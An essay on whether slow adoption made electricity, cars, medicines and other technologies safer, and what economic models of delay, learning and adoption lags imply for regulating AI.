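# Slow Adoption as a Source of Technological Safety: Electricity, Cars, Medicines and AI

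## How slow adoption could make a technology safer

Slow adoption is one explanation for why societies could bear the losses caused by dangerous new technologies such as electricity, cars and modern medicines. In its strongest form, the explanation is that a new technology took decades to spread from its first users to the general public, so its early faults hurt few people. On this account, engineers, insurers, lawmakers and ordinary users found those faults while use was still limited, and standards, laws and habits formed before most people owned or depended on the technology. The version that came into general use was therefore safer than the one the first buyers had.

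Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related argument in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. Wildavsky (1979) argued that people build up safety over time by learning from error. Pioneers suffer the effects of premature development, first models rarely work reliably, and later users share the burden of finding and fixing mistakes. But Wildavsky opposed delay, because fewer trials give people fewer mistakes to learn from and leave more errors uncorrected. His letter therefore supports only half of the slow-adoption explanation, that people have to use a technology to learn from it. The other half is that the early trials stay small. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harms before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. In those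 terms, slow adoption helps resilience by keeping early harms small enough to overcome.

AI has made this question pressing because chatbots reached a very large public within a few years of release. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI will still spread slowly in the uses where mistakes do the most harm. If slow adoption did protect people from earlier technologies, whether it also protects them from AI depends partly on whether this prediction is right.

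### Adoption, diffusion and lags

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the making of a new method or device, such as a working electric generator in a laboratory. Innovation is turning it into products people can use, such as a lamp with a company to supply the current. Adoption is the decision of one user or firm to use a technology, as when a household signed up for electricity. Diffusion is the technology's spread through a society, as when the number of such households grew from street to street and country to country. Putting a product on sale, or online for free, makes it available but does not diffuse it, because people still have to change how they work and live to use it.

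The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or group of users. One technology can have many adoption lags, since a city may get it a generation before the farms around it. The response lag is the time from the first harm to an effective correction, such as a rule, a standard or a redesign. Historians can usually date the correction, but the start of the lag is harder to date. For example, several American states had workers' compensation laws in force by 1912, but nobody kept national figures on factory and railway accidents in the mid-nineteenth century. The length of that lag depends on when one judges that accidents had become common enough to need such a law, and reasonable judgements differ by decades.

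Breadth of use is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Depth is how much they use it and for what. A family with one electric lamp and a family that cooks, heats and washes by electricity count equally towards breadth, but a fault in the supply threatens the second family far more. Exposure is the number of people or the amount of activity that a technology's harms can reach at a given time, and it depends on both breadth and depth.

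The share of people who use a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It grows very slowly at first, while the product is expensive, unreliable and unfamiliar. It grows faster as prices fall and people copy their neighbours, then levels off once most people who want the product have it. According to the slow-adoption explanation, the useful learning happens during the long early period when few people use the technology.

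Early in adoption, use can double every year or two and still seem negligible, because twice a very small share is still small. If nothing slowed this growth, six doublings would take a technology from one person in a hundred to nearly two-thirds of a population. An official who watches only the share of users may see little reason to act until most of the available time has gone.

### Counting survivals and explaining them

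The argument that humanity will survive the next technology because it survived every earlier one is a simple enumerative induction, which generalises from observed cases. Someone who has seen only white swans and expects the next to be white is reasoning the same way. Cartwright (2011), writing about randomised trials, says that such an inference needs many cases from many places, a reason to believe that the observations carry over to new cases, and an account of how far they carry. One good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough for all electrons, but the colour of birds carries over only sometimes. Causal connections often do not carry over, because many of them depend on a particular mix of circumstances.

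Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, argued that inductive inferences get their justification from facts about their subject, not from a universal template. On that view, the number of technologies humanity has survived is weak evidence about a new one until someone identifies a fact that connects the old cases to it. The number is also uncertain, because electricity, for example, might count as one technology or several hundred, and nothing in the historical record determines which.

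In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than to care or wisdom in technology policy. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats inventions as blind draws from this urn and uses the draws so far to estimate the danger in the next century.

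There are thus several possible explanations for why people have survived their inventions so far. Deadly inventions may be rare, people may have been lucky, or slow adoption may have given them time to correct their mistakes. Counting the inventions people have survived can't show which explanation is right, but each leads to different expectations about the next technology. If slow adoption is what kept past technologies safe, their record is not good evidence that a technology that spreads fast will be safe too, though it may be harmless for some other reason.

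Cartwright argues in a later paper, *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), that a result from one place is evidence for what will happen in another only if the cause can play the same role in both and its support factors are present in the new place. A support factor is whatever else a cause needs to work, as a match needs oxygen. For slow adoption, these include people who notice injuries and somebody with the power to act on them. Anyone who credits slow adoption with past safety has to show that these factors were present, and to explain why some slowly adopted technologies did great harm anyway.

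The slow adoption of earlier technologies may often have been luck, a by-product of high prices and scarce materials. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a person could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A bomb actually requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and few states have built one. This difficulty kept the number of users down, but nobody chose it as a safety measure, and Bostrom counts it as good fortune. Such luck could still have protected people, though they would have no reason to expect it again.

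### Four steps from early harm to a safer product

Slow adoption can make a technology safer in four steps: few people are exposed at first, someone detects the harm, manufacturers or standards bodies respond, and the corrected version spreads. Suppose a manufacturer sells an electric heater with a cord that overheats. In the first years only a few thousand homes have one, which limits how many fires the fault can cause. Fire investigators or insurers notice that the same heater is involved in many of these fires. The manufacturer then fits a thicker cord, or a standards body requires one. Later buyers get the safer heater, and the old ones gradually wear out.

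Most of the benefit comes from people who had not yet bought a heater when investigators found the fault, because they never own the dangerous model. If everyone had bought one in the first winter, investigators could have found the fault just as quickly, but the manufacturer would have had to replace a heater in every home.

People can learn about a technology's harms by using it, as when a fault shows up only after thousands of people have run a heater overnight. This is learning by doing. Learning by waiting comes with time, however many people use the technology, as when laboratory science improves. Slow adoption reduces learning by doing but leaves time for learning by waiting. If all knowledge of a harm comes from use, halving the number of users also halves the experience people can learn from in a given year.

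Slow adoption gives a society more time to respond to a technology's harms, but it does not ensure a response. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through a sequence of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion, which is different from holding diffusion back. Its historical examples are the rise and later fall of pedestrian road collisions and of smoking in the United Kingdom. Pedestrians became more careful, but speed limits and road safety campaigns also helped to reduce deaths. A country where cars spread slowly would have gained little from the extra time if it had taken no such measures.

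Bernardi and colleagues also distinguish reactive adaptation, which follows harm, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. The four-step chain is mainly reactive. It requires some people to be harmed early, and it counts as a safety mechanism only if they are few.

A correction is itself a new product or practice that has to spread. If owners keep their machines for twenty years, a safer design can take about that long to replace the old one. Slow turnover then reduces safety by keeping faulty machines in use. This is one reason to prefer a correction early in adoption, when few of them are in service.

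Regulators have often acted later than that. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes a common pattern in which drivers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone starts to clean them up. According to the article, control tends to catch up as growing use makes the harm harder to deny and engineers show that a remedy is feasible. The article counts this as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly first.

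### Five conditions for delay to work

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known reason to doubt that societies can correct a technology as they go. He argued, according to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of them and can still change the technology. Early on they don't know enough, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee lead in petrol or its effect on city air. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, treats this dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law.

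Contrary to Collingridge, the slow-adoption explanation holds that people have some time between learning of a harm and the point when change becomes too difficult, and that slow adoption gives them more. This is true only if the harm grows with use, appears quickly, can be traced to its cause and can be reversed, and if people respond faster than use grows.

When harm grows with the number of users, as it does with faulty heaters, slow adoption keeps the harm small while users are few. It offers little protection against something like Bostrom's hypothetical home-made nuclear bomb, because even one user could destroy a city.

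For slow adoption to make a technology safer, harm also has to show while use is still low. A latent harm, one that appears or becomes traceable only long after exposure, can go unnoticed through the whole early, flat part of the adoption curve. Other harms appear only at scale. Car exhaust disperses when there are few cars but hangs over a city when there are a million. Slow adoption delays both the harm and its discovery, and by then people have built their towns and jobs around the car. There may never be a period when the harm is known and use is still low.

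*Social Control of Technological Risks* partly answers this worry. A new technology often does damage through familiar mechanisms, such as fumes from combustion or wastes from a factory, and chemists can predict these before millions of people use the product. Such predictions can make a technology safer, but in these cases much of the safety that a simple history might credit to slow adoption comes from prior knowledge.

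People learn little from a harm if they can't tell what caused it, even if it appears quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to a failed product, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. While the causes are disputed, companies can deny fault and regulators have no obvious problem to correct.

Reversibility is the extent to which a society can stop using a technology after finding it harmful. Bostrom remarked that humanity can invent but cannot "un-invent", though people can stop using a product long before they forget how to make it. The more common obstacle is dependence. In the economic model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), some industries that adopt a new technology cannot return to the old one after a disaster. Gradual adoption helps because fewer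 industries have become dependent by then. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objected that nobody can know the cost of correction in the early days, when this advice matters most. An engineer in 1908, for example, could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. This objection weakens Collingridge's rule as a guide for designers, but it does not affect the historical question of whether people could in fact turn back.

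The remaining condition is that adoption must be slow relative to correction. If use doubles every *d* years and an effective correction takes *R* years, exposure grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) before the correction arrives. With a five-year correction time, exposure doubles if use doubles every five years, but grows thirty-two-fold if use doubles every year. Whether adoption is slow enough therefore depends on how long correction takes. Even a technology that takes forty years to come into general use will do so before its safety rules are in place if the rules take fifty.

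## What formal models say about delay, learning and risk

The doubling formula works only while few people use a technology, because use can't grow beyond the whole population. A logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, allows for this limit. It assumes that the odds of adoption, the share of people who use the technology divided by the share who don't, grow at a constant rate *k*. When adoption rises from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from one-ninth to nine, a factor of 81. If that takes *T* years, then *k* = (ln 81)/*T*.

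Suppose someone notices a harm when 1% of people use the technology, and an effective correction takes another ten years. If going from 10% to 90% takes 40 years, *k* is about 0.11 a year, and the ratio of users to non-users triples in those ten years, from 1/99 to 1/33. About 3% of people use the technology when the correction arrives. If the same climb takes four years, the ratio grows 59,049-fold, and more than 99% of people use the technology when the correction arrives. Over the ten years, every 100 people in the population accumulate a total of about 18 years of use in the slow case and about 580 in the fast one.

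In this example, the speeds of adoption and correction matter only relative to each other. If correcting the fast technology took one year instead of ten, the correction would arrive at 3% adoption, as it does with the slow technology. Early detection also matters. If nobody noticed the slow technology's harm until 10% of people used it, 25% would be using it by the time of the correction.

The example assumes that people notice the harm at a certain level of use, regardless of how long that takes. Suppose instead that 0.1% of people have the technology at launch and the harm is noticed five years later. By then the slow technology has reached about 0.2% of people and the fast one about 20%. So if people learn by waiting, slow adoption means that fewer people are using the technology when the harm is discovered and fewer start using it before the correction. If they learn by doing, slow adoption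 reduces only the second number, and it delays the discovery, because the slow technology would take 21 years to go from 0.1% to 1% and the fast one about two. Most of the disagreement among economists who have modelled the question arises because they assume different kinds of learning.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which every industry starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, so the expected wait is 1/λ years. From then on, any industry that uses the technology does damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some industries would do more damage than others. An industry that has already switched is unable to go back with probability η. An imaginary planner, who counts everyone's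 gains and losses, decides at each moment which industries should use the new technology.

The planner's belief that a disaster is coming, μ, falls as long as none arrives:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A year without a disaster is slightly more likely if the technology is safe, so each one is mild evidence of safety. Because of the factor μ(1 − μ), the belief changes fastest when the planner is most unsure. The equation is easier to use with odds, which are multiplied by e^(−λ*t*) over *t* years. A 20% belief that the technology is dangerous means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the expected wait for a disaster from a dangerous technology is 20 years, then after 20 years without one the odds are 0.25/e, or about 0.09, and the belief has fallen to about 8%.

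An industry should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment (μλ), times the chance that the industry can't switch back (η), times the loss if it never can. This last term includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As the planner comes to believe that a disaster is less likely and the new technology improves, the planner lets industries switch in order of potential damage, from lowest to highest.

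Acemoglu and Lensman put rough numbers on this for AI. They start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. If one is coming, the expected wait is 20 years. Half of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%, while the planner discounts the future at 4%. The table gives the belief that a disaster is coming and the best share of industries to have switched, both calculated from these values and the adoption rule.

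| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years in one case and almost 60 in the other. In both cases, adoption barely rises for two decades and then speeds up, because the planner commits most of the economy only after the belief has become small.

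The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, apart from a small head start in the first two decades, for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's quality, so a disaster does more harm if the technology improves faster. At a 4% discount rate, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Second, waiting gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. Losing the first year of benefits that grow at 2.6% reduces their present value by about 1.4%, compared with 0.2% for benefits that grow at 3.8%.

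This result depends on the damage being large. When an industry's damage is smaller than the output it gets from the new technology, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt more, although they still favour gradual adoption. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. The faster growth rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, and as that gap closes, the best level of adoption falls to zero. With a discount rate of 6%, the present values would not be nearly so large.

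Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the social damage, so damage of four counts as two. With 2.6% growth, firms in about 92% of industries would have switched after 30 years, although the best share at that point is 29%. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, because an industry can be very harmful to others and profitable for its owners, as when a social media company earns money from disinformation.

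A uniform tax on use would slow all the firms down but could not change the order in which they switch. To change the order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a rule that bars the most harmful industries from using the technology until the risk is low enough. The best tax eventually falls to zero if people learn faster than the technology improves (λ is greater than the technology's growth rate). If they learn more slowly, the tax keeps rising because the growing damage outweighs the growing confidence.

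In this model, however, the planner learns equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification as reasonable for AI, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. They also say early adoption might help people learn, but leave that case to later work.

### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) considers the case where harms show only through use, so a society that waits ten years to adopt AI may know no more about its harms than when it started.

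Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of adoption *x* between zero and one. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period equals *x*, so full adoption always reveals the truth and zero adoption reveals nothing. In the second period the planner chooses again, and that period's result is given a weight of δ.

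With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only if the risk μ is below *b*/*d*, or 0.25. Suppose instead that the risk is 0.3 and the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption then has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that the technology turns out to be safe and people keep using it for a gain of 1, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 and brings the total expected gain to 0.43. A planner who waits gains nothing in the first period and faces the same 0.3 risk in the second.

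Full adoption is worthwhile as long as *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* is positive. Solving for μ gives an upper limit of (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. The January 2024 draft prints *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.61, but the payoff in its proof gives a plus sign. In this reversible case, the planner always does at least as well with a full release or none as with gradual adoption, because releasing the technology to half the users gives half the chance of finding the harm.

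The result changes if adoption is irreversible, so that people who start using the technology have to continue even after they learn that it is harmful. Full immediate adoption is then best only up to a risk of *b*/((1 + δ)*d* − δ*b*), which is 1/6.7, or about 0.15. Above that, the payoffs in the model favour a partial release, because each additional user improves the chance of discovery but may also become trapped. At a risk of 0.2 the best first-period level is about 69%. From a risk of about 0.29 upwards, it is better not to start. (The draft's printed formulas for this middle range don't follow from its payoffs either.)

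Irreversibility therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious. A planner who thinks the risk is 0.2 would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but holds back when learning is possible and adoption can't be undone. A mildly pessimistic planner, who thinks the risk is 0.27 and would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn, still has a reason to try it on some people. Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for learning that needs no adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Lab learning gives no reason to adopt sooner or later if adoption is reversible, but if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should wait for the lab results.

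Gans doesn't think either kind of learning always applies. Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do, but badly when the harm depends on how large numbers of people react. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making schoolwork harder to assess, but over time it might also give them new ways to learn. A short trial would probably pick up the direct effect and miss the adjustment that follows.

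A few months later, in a newspaper-style commentary titled *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments to find AI's harms while people can still limit the damage. This advice fits the irreversible version of the model much better than the reversible one, where small experiments are never the best choice.

### The size of a useful trial

In Gans's model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful rises in direct proportion to adoption, so if 1% of people use it, the chance is 1%. This is a severe assumption for a product like a heater with a bad cord, since use in a few thousand homes would be enough to reveal the fault.

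*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a more flexible rule, in which a release to *n* people has a (*n*/κ)^α chance of producing useful information. Here κ is the number of people needed for certainty, and α is less than one. If κ is a tenth of the population and α is one half, a release to 1% of the population has a 32% chance of producing useful information, and a release to 2.5% has a 50% chance. As α approaches zero, even a tiny trial is almost certain to produce useful information, which is roughly the hope behind clinical trials of new medicines.

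The slow-adoption explanation works only if α or κ is small, because early users have to reveal much more than their share of the information. Whether this is plausible depends on how common the harm is. If a product injures one user in ten, almost any trial will include several injuries. If it injures one in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including even one injury, and a trial of 2,000 has nearly twice that chance. So learning about a rare harm is roughly proportional to the number of users until that number is large, as Gans assumed. Even if a trial of 2,000 people does include one injury, that may not be enough to identify the cause.

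Guerreiro and colleagues also find that developers test on too many people, or skip the test and release to everyone. The best trial size depends on the value of the information divided by the expected harm from exposing one more person. Developers overestimate this ratio because they ignore most of the harm to others and, by assumption, are more optimistic than the rest of society. When α is one half, trial size rises with the square of the ratio, so a developer whose ratio is twice society's runs a trial four times as large, up to the limit κ.

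Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve this problem if they agreed with the regulator about the risk. But a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay little and releases the product anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a product may go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and then uses the trial results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They compare this to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release its Claude Mythos model only to selected users at first. The policy relies on the regulator being able to withdraw the product, since in their main model a withdrawn product does no further harm.

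### Speed limits

Most real technologies allow some learning as they grow and some as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date, and it can never scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares relatively more about the gains, or relatively less about the harms, than society does.

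The two kinds of learning can depend on each other in this model. For example, a side effect that takes ten years to develop might be discovered only through wide use over a long time, because one year of wide use might be too short and ten years of use by a small group might involve too few people. Later information can also change how people interpret earlier results, as when doctors reexamine old records after discovering a new disease. This model describes latent harms more closely than one in which each kind of learning supplies separate facts.

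Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator sets at each date based on what it has learned by then. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

Their first theorem shows that no other tax or limit in the class they study gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, across all the ways in which the firm might be learning. The same holds if the regulator is also unsure how far the firm's interests differ from society's. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than to steer the technology itself, and the speed limit achieves that. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower than the cap. Because it is keener on the technology than society is, its reasons for holding back would make society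 want to hold back too, so its private information can only help.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if, at every point, no other policy would be at least as good in every case the regulator considers possible and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee for both kinds of uncertainty. Some more complicated tax schemes give the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later have a reason to abandon them.

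Neither theorem establishes how fast is too fast. The cap depends on the regulator's beliefs about harm and benefit, so a regulator with bad information will set a bad cap. The policy with the best worst-case outcome can also do worse than another policy in ordinary circumstances. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), gives a reason for a hard limit as well as a tax. It models a firm that learns only by developing its technology further. If the possible harm is rare and extreme, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, the firm will usually see nothing go wrong. Each uneventful step makes it slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.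 Under many kinds of tax, it can lead the firm to continue until the possible loss to society is arbitrarily large, whereas a fixed quota stops the firm at a known point. Uneventful years would reassure both this firm and Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, but the firm has less to lose if it is wrong.

### Time to reduce the harm

In the models so far, delay gives people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. They may also use that time to make it less dangerous, for example by developing a vaccine or passing a law. In an extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model, a harmful technology can become beneficial, at a rate that falls as more people use it. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in their sense. This version is the closest to the slow-adoption explanation, in which people discover and correct a fault before the technology is widely used.

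The value of this second benefit depends on how quickly people can reduce the harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, examines this for a company that develops advanced AI and divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI below roughly 1%, without delaying any stage of development by more than a year.

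In Gan's main example, development would take 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes about 17 months with all of the company's computing power. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and the regulator could not keep to both the ceiling and the limit on delay. With sufficiently productive research, a policy of doing safety research first and then following the normal path of development leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The example's structure is more useful than its percentages, because the inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and, as Gan notes, nobody has measured the productivity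 of safety research in terms of risk.

Delay can also increase risk. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of using a given model, which builds up each month. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so more of the danger from use builds up, much as slow turnover keeps faulty machines in use.

### Applying the models to the past

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner deliberately slows adoption in response to risk. Past technologies usually had no such planner, and the high prices or scarce materials that slowed them don't necessarily keep a technology out of the most dangerous uses. In the numerical example above, damage ranges evenly from one to five times an industry's output. The average is two times output if the less harmful half of industries switch first, and four times if the more harmful half do. A historian who knew only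 that half the economy had adopted the technology could not tell which half it was, although the possible loss is twice as large in the second case.

The models also treat the response to a harm as almost automatic. After a disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner immediately switches industries back to the old technology wherever possible, and Gans's planner does so by the start of the second period. Neither has to persuade a legislature or wait for owners to replace their machines. The logistic example includes a response lag but fixes it at ten years. In practice, a harm that affects almost everyone may get a faster response than one that affects 3% of people. But with the four-year technology, the response would have to come within about a year to keep exposure as low as in the slow case, so even a faster response might come too late.

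The belief equation fits a possible but unseen catastrophe better than it fits a steady number of deaths. Many familiar harms happen repeatedly, as electric shocks and car crashes do. These began soon after people started using electricity and cars, and happened every year, so there were no years without harm to reassure anyone. People knew early on that these technologies could kill, but they had to learn how often this happened and which changes would prevent it.

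Even where the equation fits, a good outcome is weak evidence that slow adoption caused it. If the chance of disaster is 20%, a society that adopted the technology everywhere on the first day would still have an 80% chance of escaping harm. A society that waited 40 years before using it at all would have about a 97% chance, because most disasters would happen before anyone depended on the technology. Waiting would greatly reduce the risk, but a society that escaped harm by waiting would have the same record as one that was lucky. Separating the effect of waiting from luck would require data on many similar technologies that spread at different speeds.

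Acemoglu and Lensman chose the numbers in their example with AI in mind and call for better measurements of them, so the 40 to 60 years in the example also don't show that the slow spread of some older technologies was about right. If the initial chance of disaster were 5% instead of 20%, with 2.6% growth and everything else unchanged, full adoption would take about 24 years instead of 43. A historian can't get such a probability directly from the record of a past technology. The logistic example requires only four dates: the years when use passed 10% and 90%, the year people noticed a harm, and the year they had an effective correction.

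## How long past technologies took to spread

For most technologies and countries, nobody recorded the years in which use passed 10% and 90%, so economists have estimated adoption lags from other statistics, such as the tonnage of steamships or the amount of electricity generated. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

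The average lag of 45 years may overstate how long people had to find and correct a technology's faults. Much of that time passed before a country had any users, and the longest lags were in countries that adopted late.

### Estimating an adoption lag

Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of the paper, which gives a slightly longer mean lag of 47 years, explains the method. It treats a technology as a series of versions, such as successive designs of steamship. While a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a lot to what the technology can do, so use grows quickly. Once it has many, each new one adds proportionally less, and growth settles to a steady rate. Leaving out the terms for national income, the equation for a country's use of a technology in year *t* is:

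ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the year the country adopted the technology, *a* sets the height of the curve, *b* is the steady growth rate and *c* is the strength of the early burst of growth. The quantity ln(*t* − *T*) rises by about 0.2 a year five years after adoption, but by only 0.02 a year after fifty years. So a country whose growth is still slowing sharply probably adopted the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn estimate *b* and *c* from American data, assume they are the same everywhere, and find the *T* that best fits each country's statistics. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention.

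For steam and motor ships, the adoption lag runs from an American patent of 1788 to the starting year that best fits the later growth of a country's fleet, rather than to the year the country launched its first steamship. The best-fitting years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, which give lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Events unrelated to adoption can also distort a fleet's growth curve. The model explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole Japanese merchant fleet.

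In nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method's best-fitting adoption year was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of these countries had erratic statistics, and others started keeping them so late that the curve had already flattened. Comin and Hobijn dropped these cases and the least precise estimates, which left about two-thirds of the combinations.

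Researchers measure the spread of a technology with quantities such as tonnage partly because few countries counted users, and partly because a count of users does not show how much each one uses the technology. Two places can own the same machine and use it very differently, as India and Massachusetts did with cotton spindles in the nineteenth century. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) examined about 115 technologies and found that their spread does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. The share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, for example, but each home can go on adding appliances. Exposure to a fault in the supply can therefore keep growing long after the number of users has levelled off.

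Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated when countries adopted 25 technologies and how intensively they used them. On a graph of a country's use over time, a later start shifts the curve to the right and lighter use shifts it down. Countries adopted a technology an average of 42 years after its invention, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the difference in adoption lags between the two groups narrowed, but the difference in intensity widened. Shorter lags in poorer countries therefore did not bring an equal increase in exposure.

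### Two centuries of shrinking lags

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has extended these estimates to mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric vehicles. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and finds a mean lag of 41 years. The three averages of 45, 42 and 41 years are not fully independent, because all three teams used much of the same data and the same basic method.

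The table shows some of the WIPO estimates in years, with the range across countries after excluding the lowest and highest tenth.

| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
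| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

(A small negative lag is an estimation error, since no country can adopt a technology before its invention.)

In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so they concluded that the acceleration began long before digital technology or post-war globalisation. They also pointed out that the acceleration can't continue forever, since countries can't adopt a technology before it exists.

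In the trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted, the typical adoption lag in developing economies falls from about 94 years for a technology invented in 1820 to 19 years for one invented in 1950. In advanced economies it falls from about 39 years to 16. Much of the fall in the world average therefore comes from poorer countries catching up.

The most recent figures are weaker evidence than the long trend. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues counted everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they had a phone, so the two-year lag for 4G is a lag in availability. The estimates for electric vehicles cluster around 2010, when the data begin, so they may partly reflect when the counting started. The abstract also gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the study includes only two, 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years. The 15-year figure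 is closer to the average of about 16 years for everything invented since 1950.

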